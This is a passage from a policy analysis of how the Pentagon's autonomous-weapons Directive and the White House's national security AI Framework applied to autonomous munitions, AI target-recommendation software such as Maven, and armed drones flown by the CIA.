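These exemptions remove only the extra review. The central sentence and the rules on testing, training and law still apply. The department's purchasing rules must also require officials to document why a weapon is exempt.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023, and it is the easiest to interpret too broadly. Scharre noticed that, unlike the exemption for crewed vehicles and bases, it is not limited to sudden or massed attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". Almost any weapon on a robot operating in enemy territory could be described as self-defense, and an enemy tank counts as equipment even though it usually has people inside.

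The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Any one of the four officials involved in the two rounds may request a waiver. The 2012 version, read literally, required the officials to make the request together. Scharre called the provision an escape clause from the approval process. The provision does not define urgent need or specify how long a waiver lasts. However, a waiver covers only the review requirements, so the weapon would still have to allow appropriate levels of human judgment and go through testing and a legal review.

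It is hard to tell how well the process works. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review, which could mean that no proposed weapon had met the criteria or that officials had waived the requirement. In September 2023 a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon.

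### A loitering munition from proposal to fielding

A loitering munition is a small armed aircraft that circles until it finds something to attack and then dives into it. Versions that choose their own targets have existed for decades. According to Just Security, Israel's Harpy could already find and destroy enemy radars in the early 1990s, and was arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

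Suppose the Army wants a munition that searches a square ten kilometers on each side for up to 40 minutes and attacks any mobile rocket launcher it recognizes. The operator sets the search area and time limit but does not choose which launcher to attack, so the weapon is autonomous. Adding a radio link that lets an operator cancel an attack would make the munition operator-supervised but would not exempt it, because it searches for launchers rather than defending a base or vehicle against an attack in progress.

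Army researchers can build and fly an experimental version without senior review, but the Army must send a request to the Under Secretary for Policy before formal development. To show that the design allows appropriate judgment, the Army might explain that a commander will see recent surveillance of the square, know how often the software mistakes other trucks for launchers, and be able to shrink the area or shorten the flight. The reviewers must also check what the munition does if it drifts outside the square or runs out of time. It could, for instance, disarm itself and crash in an empty field. The reviewers must consider the risk to non-targets as well, including farm trucks that look like launchers from above. The Army also needs test plans and a preliminary legal review.

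If all three officials approve, the Army can develop the weapon. Testers should then try it against decoys, jamming, bad weather and launchers under camouflage nets. When the Army asks to field the weapon, it must go beyond plans and show that soldiers understand the displays and can use the weapon lawfully, that engineers can correct the software quickly, and that someone will monitor for changes, such as a new enemy truck that the classifier could misidentify. The legal review must also be complete.

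Approval does not make every later use lawful. In the US government's view, set out in *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), a commander can use a weapon that engages targets the operator did not know about at activation in an area that is itself a military objective, or against a class of military targets if the weapon is reliable enough. The square in this example contains farms, so the Army would have to meet the reliability condition. The expected harm to civilians must also not be excessive compared with the military advantage. To estimate that harm, a commander should consider how many civilians will be in the area during the flight, how well the weapon performs and how many real targets are likely to be there. The number of real targets matters because, if the square contains 300 trucks and one launcher, even a low rate of false alarms could make an attack on a farm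 truck more likely than an attack on the launcher.

The commander must also take feasible precautions, which may include monitoring the weapon or using a self-destruct mechanism. If the Army later wanted the munition to attack tanks as well, or to operate over a city, it would probably need two new approvals. In a war, the Deputy Secretary could waive them.

### Judgment or meaningful control?

Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School want a stricter standard. They object that the Directive does not make clear what level of judgment is appropriate, and Human Rights Watch adds that it is unclear who will decide. They prefer "meaningful human control", because control covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. They want states to prohibit weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without such control, to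 prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and to regulate the rest.

The Directive's defenders have mostly emphasized continuity and clarity. Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) that the update was "not a major policy change". In 2026 he told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the Pentagon had drafted the text to adapt to new technologies. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, argued that people had misunderstood the policy in opposite ways. Human Rights Watch once described the 2012 version as a moratorium, while some Pentagon leaders treated it as a bureaucratic barrier. Kahn explained that the policy determines when a weapon needs extra scrutiny, without prohibiting or permitting any specific type.

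That description is fair, but it doesn't answer the complaint about vagueness. The 2018 US paper answers it better by arguing that any fixed level of human involvement would be wrong for some weapons. A ship's last-ditch missile defense, for example, would be close to useless if a person had to approve every shot.

The critics are right that "appropriate" has no definition. They are only partly right about who decides, because the Directive names the officials for every weapon that needs senior review, but the public can't see what those officials decided or why. "Meaningful" is probably no clearer. Just Security considers the two terms equally ambiguous, and Human Rights Watch (2018) itself listed "meaningful", "effective" and "appropriate" as qualifiers that states had added to show that human control should not be illusory.

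The choice between "judgment" and "control" matters more than the choice of adjective. An operator who approves strikes by reflex meets neither standard, because the critics' idea of control includes judgment. But a commander who thinks carefully, launches a weapon and then has no way to stop it can meet the US standard if the preparation was good enough, and might still fail a standard that requires the physical ability to prevent harm.

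The prohibitions make the largest practical difference. If the Army's munition searched for people carrying rifles instead of rocket launchers, the critics' proposal would ban it, but senior officials could approve it under the Directive. Anyone who thinks software should never select a person to kill therefore has a strong reason to reject the Directive, even if it defined "appropriate" better.

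Flexibility also has a drawback. Saxon predicted that faster autonomous technology, and the pressure to gain a military advantage from it, would eventually make the Directive's standard "ineffective and irrelevant". The limits on time and area would still restrain a very fast weapon, but the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" sets no minimum. As combat speeds up, officials could accept less and less human involvement and call each new level appropriate.

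### Is a human "always in the loop"?

Pentagon statements sometimes describe a stricter rule than the one in the Directive. After NSPM-11 ordered an update, a defense official told NOTUS that the department ensures a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that, under the Directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

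"Appropriate levels of human judgment" does not require a person to approve each engagement, because the Department of Defense has a process for approving autonomous weapons and exempts some of them from senior review.

The official may have meant only that a person always decides to activate the weapon and remains responsible for what it does. In the same statement, the official placed responsibility on the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself", which fits the Directive. But this looser meaning of "in the loop" also covers a soldier who buries a landmine and walks away.

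The statement might instead describe current practice. Just Security knew of no reports that the US had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, although the Pentagon has not directly denied doing so. Even as a description of practice, "always" is too strong, because Patriot and Aegis have modes that let them fire without approval for each shot. If the Pentagon does keep a person in the loop for offensive strikes, it could stop without changing the Directive.

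## Which document governed when both applied to a weapon?

The Directive supplied the detailed rules for weapons, and the Framework's prohibitions almost certainly also applied to them. The Framework's minimum practices for high-impact uses may have applied to weapons that used AI, but neither document settles the question. A Pentagon official suggested in 2024 that they did, and that the department would revisit the Directive. But the department had not revised it by June 2026, when NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25.

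### The one sentence about weapons

The Framework mentioned the Directive only once. At the end of the list of high-impact uses, the White House wrote that AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon systems was "covered by the policies articulated in" the Directive "and successor or related policies".

Under that sentence, the Directive governed such weapons. The sentence also covered semi-autonomous weapons, such as a missile that uses AI to home in on a target chosen by an operator. Because it extended to "successor" policies, the Pentagon could change the rules for weapons by rewriting the Directive, without going back to the Deputies Committee, which controlled changes to the Framework.

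The sentence does not settle whether weapons were exempt from the minimum practices, because "covered by" does not mean "covered only by". The Framework was more explicit elsewhere. A footnote listed six kinds of activity that the Framework "does not govern", and weapons were not among them. The Framework also placed all federal AI under "either" OMB's civilian memorandum or the Framework itself, but it included no such either/or rule for itself and the Directive.

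NSM-25 addresses the question only indirectly. Its public text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI policy documents as *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), never mentions the Directive or autonomous weapons. It required the Framework to treat AI that met the "principal basis" test as high-impact, with no exception for weapons. The target recognizer in an autonomous munition would seem to meet that test, since the munition attacks based on the recognizer's output. The memorandum's classified annex might address weapons, but an official said before publication that it dealt primarily with threats from adversaries.

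The Directive is older than the Framework and does not mention it, but the Department of Defense described the Directive's senior approvals as "supplementary to the requirements in other applicable policies", so the Department expected other rules to apply to the same weapon.

### The two sets of rules compared

The Framework applied to a use of AI rather than to a kind of weapon, as the Directive does. They also differed in who learned about the results. The Directive requires little reporting outside the Pentagon, but Congress has added reporting requirements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the department must notify Congress of any waiver and tell the defense committees about any change to the Directive within 30 days. It must also report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

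| | The Framework's rules for high-impact AI | The Directive |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rule | AI output is a principal basis for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks | A weapon has autonomous or semi-autonomous functions |
| Is AI needed? | Yes | No |
| Stage | Before an agency uses the AI, and for as long as it does | Design, development, testing, fielding and use |
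| What people must do | Consider or oversee AI-based decisions, and guard against relying on the AI too much | Exercise appropriate levels of judgment over the use of force, which the design must allow |
| Who approves | The agency's own officials, with no fixed approver | Three senior Pentagon officials, twice, unless the weapon is exempt |
| Who can waive | The agency's Chief AI Officer can waive any minimum practice, for up to a year at a time | The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but not the other rules |
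| What officials report | A yearly inventory and each waiver to the president's national security adviser, and a yearly public count of waivers | Reasons for exemptions in internal records, and reports to Congress under separate statutes |

Only the Directive covers a ship's gun that follows fixed rules and uses no AI. Both documents applied to a munition that recognizes rocket launchers with a trained image classifier. The Framework applied only to the classifier, while the Directive covers the whole weapon, including its controls, safety mechanisms and ordinary software.

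For that munition, many of the minimum practices would have repeated what the Directive already required, such as realistic testing, operator training and monitoring after fielding. The Directive is stricter about testing, because it requires trials against an adaptive enemy. But several of the Framework's practices have no close equivalent in the Directive:

- showing that AI suits the task better than the alternatives, and that its benefits meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks
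- documenting where the training data came from and whether it covers the conditions the system will meet (the Directive requires data sources that personnel can audit, but not this assessment)
- giving operators a protected way to report unsafe or prohibited uses
- listing the use in the inventory for the national security adviser.

If the Directive displaced the minimum practices, weapons programs could skip these steps.

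### Three ways to read the sentence

The simplest reading is that the Directive alone governed weapons. Breaking Defense came close to this reading in 2024, reporting that the Framework "largely defers" to the Directive on autonomous weapons and adds no significant new restrictions on them. The main argument for it is that the Directive already bound the Pentagon, so the Framework's sentence about the Directive would have achieved nothing if it merely repeated that fact. The sentence also comes at the end of the high-impact list, where a reader wondering why weapons were missing would naturally take it as the explanation.

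This reading is too broad, though, if it is applied to the whole Framework. The sentence was in the section on high-impact uses, while the prohibitions had their own section. Under this reading, the nuclear prohibition would not cover AI in a weapon that carries out part of a nuclear strike. It is hard to believe that the White House meant to lift that prohibition for weapons a page later without mentioning it. The Framework also required all military AI to adhere to the Political Declaration, which explicitly covers autonomy. It is more plausible that the Directive displaced only the minimum practices.

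That narrower version also has a problem, because the Framework applied to the CIA, which the Directive does not bind. If the sentence exempted weapons from the minimum practices at every agency, neither the practices nor the Directive would have covered an armed CIA drone, unless the sentence also extended the Directive to the CIA. The White House probably intended neither result and may have been thinking only of the Pentagon.

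Another possibility is that both sets of rules applied in full and the stricter one governed. Officials came closest to endorsing this on the eve of publication, in the White House's *Background Press Call* (2024). A reporter asked about a ban on autonomous weapons and about Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI for targeting. One official answered that the Framework required adherence to the Directive, and that "in addition to that" it set out prohibited and high-impact uses "that are relevant". This suggests that the rules were cumulative, but the official did not specify whether the high-impact rules were relevant to weapons, targeting software or both.

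Neither document has a clause giving priority to the stricter rule. The Pentagon usually would not have needed one, because it could satisfy both documents by meeting the more demanding requirement. Whether both sets of rules applied matters most clearly for waivers. Suppose the Deputy Secretary waived senior review for a new munition during a war. If both applied, the Army would still have owed a written assessment of the AI's risks and benefits, unless the Chief AI Officer waived that separately. If the Directive had displaced the minimum practices, the Deputy Secretary's waiver would have been enough, though the Army would still have had to test the weapon and review its legality.

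On this cumulative reading, the sentence about weapons is only a reminder. That counts against the reading, but not decisively, because policy documents often contain reminders. For example, the Framework directed agencies to comply with international humanitarian law, which already bound them.

The remaining reading is that the Framework set minimum requirements and the Directive supplied the process for meeting them. The White House called the minimum practices a "minimum baseline" and told agencies to add to them where particular uses carried other risks. The Directive's reviewers would have checked these practices along with everything else, so the Army would not have gone through a separate review for the Framework. The sentence's purpose would then be to identify the process for weapons, not to exempt them from anything.

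The framework's text does not quite establish that it set a floor for AI in weapons. The phrase "minimum baseline" described the practices for high-impact AI, and whether AI in weapons counted as high-impact is disputed. The best evidence that the framework set a floor comes from the Pentagon.

### The Pentagon's promise to revisit the Directive

On 29 October 2024, five days after the White House published the Framework, John Turner confirmed in an interview that the Pentagon would revisit the Directive to make sure it complied with the new instructions, DefenseScoop's *How DOD will help agencies comply with the White House's new rules* (2024) reported. Turner was the acting deputy for policy in the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. That morning he had co-led a meeting to organize work on the 66 actions in the Framework, NSM-25 and its annex.

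Turner described the new risk practices as an "umbrella", with lethal autonomous weapons as one of the smaller categories underneath. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the Directive had displaced the practices. But the remark was loose, because Turner was speaking about NSM-25 and OMB's civilian memorandum together, and the civilian memorandum did not apply to national security systems.

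A week later DefenseScoop added a more careful written statement from Turner, who said the Directive's approval processes were "well positioned to incorporate the minimum risk practices". If weapons had been exempt from those practices, there would have been nothing to incorporate. But the statement did not mention rewriting the Directive, so it could have meant that reviewers would apply the practices under the existing text.

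No revision of the Directive followed before June 2026. On 26 March 2026, the Congressional Research Service still gave January 2023 as the date of the latest update. On 5 June, the White House ordered an update in NSPM-11, with a review every year after that. CSIS noted that the Directive had never before been on a fixed revision cycle. In late July, an article in Just Security still described the update as "pending".

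Turner had promised to revisit the Directive, not necessarily to change it. Officials may have reviewed the text and found it adequate, or put the practices into lower-level guidance, which the Under Secretary for Policy can issue. Politics is another likely reason the Directive stayed the same. Breaking Defense had already written in October 2024 that a Trump administration might well remove all the new guardrails, and the Pentagon had less than three months to act before he took office.

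The floor reading probably best describes what officials intended, because it fits the Pentagon's statements and gives the sentence about weapons a purpose. But it had little visible effect on the published rules. An Army program manager who consulted the Directive in 2025 would have found no instruction to compare AI with the alternatives or to enter the weapon in the inventory, much as if the Directive had governed alone.

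### What deference gained and cost

Supporters of deference can argue that the Directive already provided a more suitable process for weapons than the Framework did. The working group that advises the Directive's senior reviewers includes lawyers, the department's operational testing office and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. In a second review, many of the same people would have had to answer nearly the same questions about whether the same classifier worked. They can also argue that a second review would have focused too narrowly on the AI, because the Directive lists many other causes of failure, including human error, jamming, decoys and lost communications.

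A single familiar process also suited the administration's wider argument that clear rules speed up progress on AI. In Breaking Defense's *Clear guardrails mean faster progress on AI* (2024), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan compared AI rules to railway regulation, which let trains run faster because people could trust the rails. "Uncertainty breeds caution," he told an audience at National Defense University. This is a good reason to have one process for weapons, but it also counts against the sentence in the Framework, because that sentence left program managers unsure whether the minimum practices applied.

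Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, was more worried about overregulation. In Just Security, Pugh urged officials to keep reassessing the prohibited and high-impact categories so they did not "unduly" limit national security uses, since China would not respect American limits. Leaving weapons to the Directive avoided another layer of rules in the area where military competition is most direct.

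The Framework's deference to the Directive also made the rules for weapons more durable, although nobody seems to have offered this as a reason at the time. The Pentagon issued the Directive under its own authority, so it remained in force when the president rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance. If the White House had moved the rules for weapons into the Framework, they would have been rescinded too.

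But deference kept decisions about weapons inside the department that wanted to use them. Deeks argued in Just Security that when agencies use AI in secret, they should have to justify it to people "somewhat removed from the fray". The Framework's inventory would have partly met this standard, because the national security adviser would have seen a description of each weapon's AI, its risks and how the Pentagon was managing them. The check would have been modest, since the adviser also works for the president and had no explicit power under the Framework to block a use.

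Deference also preserved some of the inconsistency that the White House wanted to reduce. Brianna Rosen, formerly of the National Security Council, wrote in the same collection that agencies had been following a "fragmented patchwork" of rules and processes. Because weapons had separate rules, the same classifier could need one set of documents when used on a headquarters screen and another when used in a munition.

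Not applying the Framework's minimum practices mattered most for weapons that are exempt from senior review. A munition that chooses its own targets already needs two rounds of approval, so the practices would have added mainly an analysis of data and alternatives, plus an entry in the inventory. A semi-autonomous missile with an AI seeker gets no senior review, so the Framework would have made more difference by requiring a written case for using AI and a report to someone outside the Pentagon. Congress has since required reports on lethal autonomous weapons, but they do not cover this missile because an operator selects its targets.

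Even if every minimum practice had applied to weapons, the Pentagon would still largely have been checking itself, because its own officials could carry out the evaluations and grant the waivers.

The case for a single process is still stronger than the case for two full reviews, but it doesn't justify leaving weapons out of the inventory. The White House could have kept the Directive's reviewers in charge and added a sentence requiring the Pentagon to report the AI in its weapons, including weapons exempt from senior review. Adding this requirement later would also have been fairly easy, because the Deputies Committee could amend the Framework without a new presidential memorandum.

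## Which rules cover AI that recommends targets but does not fire?

Neither document set specific rules for software that recommends military targets. The Directive excludes such software because it is not a weapon, but still binds the officer who orders the strike. The Framework probably treated much of this software as high-impact, depending on how heavily people relied on its output. The law of war applies to the strike either way.

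### How Maven turns data into a strike

The best-documented system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a program that began in 2017 with software for sorting drone footage. In September 2026 a Pentagon official said more than 100,000 people used Maven, about twice as many as in January (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). In March the Deputy Secretary of Defense had ordered officials to make it a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget but does not make it a weapon.

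Maven first brings data together. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had connected it to 179 data sources by 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Systems like Maven draw on drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted communications and other data. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, estimated that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting such data and 3 percent analyzing it.

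Image-recognition models search video and satellite feeds and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts are responsible for confirming or rejecting the labels. Commanders can also have the system list targets of a certain kind, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance, as Klare explained in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). After a strike, the system can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

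The next step is to match each target with a weapon. An algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other units that could carry out the strike, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to reach the target. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* calls this tool the AI Asset Tasking Recommender and says it also factors in which munition would suit the target.

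Finally, a person approves the strike. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user orders it on the same screen and then watches the result. Maven doesn't launch the weapon itself, as Tech Brew pointed out. But it makes the path from detection to order very short, so how much checking happens in between depends mostly on the procedures of the headquarters using it.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, became part of this process in late 2024, when Palantir connected Maven to Anthropic's model Claude. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, said that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop courses of action, and find patterns over time in thousands of detections. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS said they made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold speedup from image recognition, though neither figure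 measures accuracy.

Language models also change what an officer has to check. Anyone can see whether a yellow box on an image contains a truck, but it is much harder to check a model's conclusion, based on where the truck has driven over the past three weeks, that it belongs to a rocket unit.

Central Command used Claude through Maven in its 2026 campaign against Iran, according to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026). In March, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautioned that it was unclear exactly how the military was using such tools there. The Pentagon later credited Maven with helping it strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, but that total does not show how many of the targets the software proposed.

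The Pentagon has since been replacing Claude after a contract dispute. Anthropic wanted to keep restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to allow "any lawful use". Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) that by September 2026 the department was about to finish moving its classified AI work to other models. Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons did not cover much the same software that the Directive does not cover, since it would not have stopped Claude from recommending targets for a person to approve.

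### Why the Directive does not cover the software

The Department of Defense's 2023 Directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". On an ordinary reading, this covers software that recommends targets but cannot fire, however much it influences the choice of target.

The Directive could be read more broadly, because it uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of a weapon system, which has long included the equipment and personnel a weapon needs to be self-sufficient. If a missile could not find a target without Maven, Maven might be part of the weapon. But most missiles don't depend on Maven this way, because a crew can enter coordinates from any source.

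Because of this exclusion, the Directive's rules on testing, displays and auditable data apply to the missile but not to the software that put the target on the list, even if decoys could fool that software just as easily.

The Directive does require the officer who approves the strike to use "appropriate care". An officer who approves a recommendation without reading it might therefore violate the Directive, even though the Directive did not require anyone to test the software.

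### Who selected the 50 targets?

Suppose software finds 400 possible targets in a region, scores them, and puts the top 50 on a list. The list contains rocket launchers, radars, ammunition depots and five enemy commanders. An officer with the authority to order strikes approves the list, and crews launch a guided missile at each target.

The missiles count as semi-autonomous only if an operator selected their targets. The Directive's glossary defines target selection as identifying a target or specific group of targets "for engagement". The software identified all 50, but they became targets for engagement only when the officer approved them. The Directive allows software to cue targets, and the officer could have removed any entry, so the better reading is that the officer selected the targets. The missiles would then be semi-autonomous and would not need senior review.

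The Directive defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, which fits this case badly. The officer at headquarters operates neither, while the crew operates the missile but only enters the coordinates it receives. On a strict reading, no operator selected the target. That can't be the intended result, because planners have long chosen targets for missiles that other people launch. It is more sensible to treat the officer and crew together as the operator. Still, the definition seems written for someone choosing a target at a weapon's controls, rather than for a headquarters working through a ranked list.

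The missile's category under the Directive depends on who controls the decision to select targets, not on how carefully that person makes it. An officer who studies the images for every entry and removes six has selected the targets, and so has one who reads a one-page summary and approves all 50 with a click. The definition does not settle whether the second officer exercised human judgment in any useful sense.

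Instead of approving a list, the officer could approve a rule that told the software to send the location of every launcher it scored above 90 percent straight to the missiles. Nobody would have picked an individual target, and a type of launcher is not a specific target group, so the missile would not meet the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. Taken alone, it might not be an autonomous weapon either, since it would only fly to coordinates that a separate program had chosen.

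Officials could solve this by treating the program and the missile as one weapon system that selects and engages targets without further human input. That seems right, and the combined system would then need senior review. But the 2023 directive doesn't tell officials to combine the two, so a program manager who wanted to avoid review could describe them as separate systems.

Gubrud (2015) complained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the Directive gave weapons classed as semi-autonomous "a green light" for immediate development, acquisition and use. The complaint is stronger now because an operator may select targets by accepting most of what a program proposes.

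### Did the Framework treat the list as high-impact?

The White House had not yet rescinded the Framework when the campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026, so it still formally applied to the Pentagon's targeting software. Ordering 50 missile strikes clearly creates significant risks, so the main question was whether the software's output was "a principal basis" for the order.

The answer is very probably yes for the officer who approved everything with a click, because there was little else to base the decision on. It is less clear for the officer who studied each entry, because OPM's reasoning about independent review would suggest the answer is no.

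But the careful officer reviewed only 50 of the 400 candidates, and the software determined which 350 were left out. Its ranking may have been a principal basis for choosing these targets over the others, even if the officer verified every target on the list. This is a good reason to treat ranking software as high-impact regardless of how well people check its results, though the Framework's wording did not settle the point.

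The Framework applied to each AI function, so the Pentagon would have had to answer the question separately for each function of Maven. Detection and ranking are the most likely to have been a principal basis for the decision. Matching targets with weapons looks more like logistics, but a larger bomb can kill people in the building next door. A language model's summary could also have been a principal basis if the officer read nothing else.

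Software that identified each of the five men as an enemy commander and put him on a strike list arguably classified him as a national security threat, which would have triggered the Framework's presumption for such cases.

The conditional ban on casualty estimates is easier to apply because it depended on what the software did, not on how much people relied on it. It would not have covered a program that only ranked targets by military value. Its testing and oversight conditions would have applied if the program also predicted how many civilians each strike would kill, or if planners used image recognition to look for civilians near a target. Sandboxx reported that Maven can distinguish civilians from friendly and enemy forces.

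Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a simpler Palantir tool, the "collateral concern check," which searches within a certain distance of a proposed target for places on the No Strike List, a worldwide list of certain civilian facilities. The user chooses the distance, the other databases to search, and how many checks to run. The ban might not have applied to this tool, because looking up addresses in a database may not be AI and a list of buildings does not show whether anyone is inside. Yet a planner could easily take an empty result as a sign that no civilians were at risk.

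The public can't find out how the Pentagon classified any of these functions, because the Framework did not require agencies to publish their inventories of high-impact uses.

### What else binds the officer

The law of war applies to every attack, whatever software helped to plan it. The officer must respect the limit on excessive civilian harm and take feasible precautions, including steps to verify that each target is lawful.

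These duties apply to each of the 50 strikes separately. If the software identifies targets correctly 95 percent of the time, a list of 50 will contain two or three mistakes on average, and an officer who approves the list as a whole has no way to find them. How much checking is feasible depends on the circumstances. The officer may have only seconds to check a launcher that is about to fire, but has plenty of time to check an ammunition depot that has stood in the same place for years. Approving the whole list in one click is therefore hardest to defend for targets that don't move.

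Verification also depends on knowing how good the information is. Voss argued in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (2025) that a leader's certainty about a target's identity and military value almost always rests on intelligence analysis. If software does part of that analysis, an officer who doesn't know its error rate can't judge how certain the identification is. The law of war requires the officer to act reasonably on the available information, but it does not specify which tests the military must run on a recommendation algorithm.

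Armed forces turn these general duties into procedures through rules of engagement, target lists and collateral damage estimation, according to *Law of War (LoW) Advanced* (2018), a US military training course. Rules of engagement are orders, so an officer can face punishment for ignoring them. The rules might, for example, require a general's approval for a strike that would probably kill civilians. The rules for a particular operation are often secret, so it is hard for outsiders to know whether they cover AI.

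The Joint Chiefs of Staff also publish standards for developing targets. Their 2016 manual covers procedures for identifying and approving targets and warns that a lack of "due diligence" can have negative strategic repercussions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*. Because these standards concern the target rather than the weapon, they are a more natural place than the Directive for rules about AI-recommended target lists.

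In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that opened the way to more use of AI in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which relied on Bloomberg's account of internal documents. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) reports that the Air Force reissued its own targeting doctrine on 1 May, with 50 revised definitions from the joint publication and new requirements on mitigating civilian harm.

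Those requirements are part of a wider Pentagon program on civilian harm. The program's 2022 action plan had 11 objectives, including measures against misidentifying targets and a standard process for collecting data on harm to civilians (The Intercept, 2022). News organizations reported in 2025 that the department was moving to close offices that ran the program. The requirements in the Air Force's doctrine are of limited use if too few people remain to help commanders follow them. However, the Pentagon's inspector general still used the plan as a standard in May 2026, when it published an evaluation of how effectively the department had implemented it (DoD OIG, 2026).

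Collateral damage estimation also has weaknesses that predate AI. A 2010 Joint Staff study called for checking the military's methods against real-world data, and a 2018 follow-up repeated the call, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data*. It is hard to tell whether AI improves on human estimates if nobody has properly measured how accurate those estimates are. Old data can mislead both people and software. The No Strike List can be out of date, and outdated maps were the most likely cause of a US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed more than 170 people.

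### Should the Directive cover decision support?

In 2026 the House Armed Services Committee proposed making the Pentagon update its policies, including the Directive, to cover AI that helps people decide on the use of force, according to JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Section 1513 of the committee's annual defense bill would apply to AI intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" such decisions, including systems for developing targets and choosing weapons. The Senate's bill would instead require human judgment when the military uses AI to plan attacks.

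Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called the House proposal a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Clark said conventional planning has built-in checks and balances because it involves many people with different expertise, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its decision. Using AI could remove many of those checks. CSIS reported that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the Iraq war, with about 20 people compared with the cell's more than 2,000.

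Others want to change the Directive's definitions. CSIS proposes treating the AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system, which would bring the ranking software and the missiles under the same rules. Just Security argued for a smaller update that would clarify how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be and where AI agents fit. AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps by themselves, are becoming a practical concern because the military is working on an agentic tool to give commanders new target options "within seconds", according to Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*.

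If the definition treated the software and missiles as one weapon system, that system would still be exempt from senior review as long as an officer approved the list of 50 targets, because it would be semi-autonomous. But the Directive's rules on testing, training and understandable displays would apply to the software. Senior review would also apply if the officer approved a rule for choosing targets instead of a list.

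The opposing view is that existing law is enough because it holds the operator and the chain of command responsible, a point the Pentagon official made to NOTUS. A commander who orders an unlawful strike can't blame a bad recommendation from Maven or a careless analyst. Relying on existing law also avoids having to decide which programs a new rule should cover. Maps, weather forecasts and fuel calculations can all "materially influence" an attack, so a broad rule could cover far more software than intended.

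There is also a practical objection to applying the Directive to targeting software. The Pentagon designed the Directive for weapons, which it develops and fields in stages, but engineers can change software every week. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, supports congressional oversight but warned Air & Space Forces Magazine that it would be hard to loosen restrictions quickly enough as the technology improved. If officials had to repeat a senior review after each substantial change to an algorithm, commanders might have to keep using an older, less accurate version.

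These are good arguments against sending every recommendation tool through senior review, but weaker ones against testing. Command responsibility gives officers a strong reason to be careful, but an officer looking at a list of 50 targets can't work out how often the software mistakes a farm truck for a launcher. Someone has to measure that beforehand, under realistic conditions, and tell the officer the result. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* suggested one way to do this without a central approval process, which is to give the combatant commands their own data and evaluation teams to support their AI tools.

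The Pentagon could put testing and training rules for targeting software in the Directive or in a separate policy, and reserve the three-official approval for weapons that choose their own targets. The House proposal would allow this, because it calls for guidelines and does not specifically require senior review. The Pentagon would still need to define which software the rules cover. A sensible definition would include programs that nominate or rank targets or estimate civilian harm, and exclude weather forecasting software.

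## Which other uses of force escaped one document or both?

The Directive does not apply to force used by agencies outside the Pentagon, and within the Pentagon it excludes cyber tools and unarmed aircraft. The Framework covered much of what the Directive excludes, but only where the AI was part of a national security system. An armed robot at a border post could therefore fall outside both documents, although OMB's rules for civilian AI would usually apply to it.

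### An armed drone flown by the CIA

If the CIA flew an armed drone that used AI to recognize a truck and guide a missile to it, the Directive would not apply. Paragraph 1.1.a limits the Directive to "organizational entities within the DoD", and the CIA is a separate agency. The National Security Agency is also an intelligence agency, but it is part of the Department of Defense, so the Directive applies to it.

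If the CIA borrowed a drone that the Air Force had developed for itself, the Directive would have required the drone's design to allow appropriate levels of human judgment. But the Directive's rules for people who use a weapon, such as those on training and appropriate care, would not bind CIA officers.

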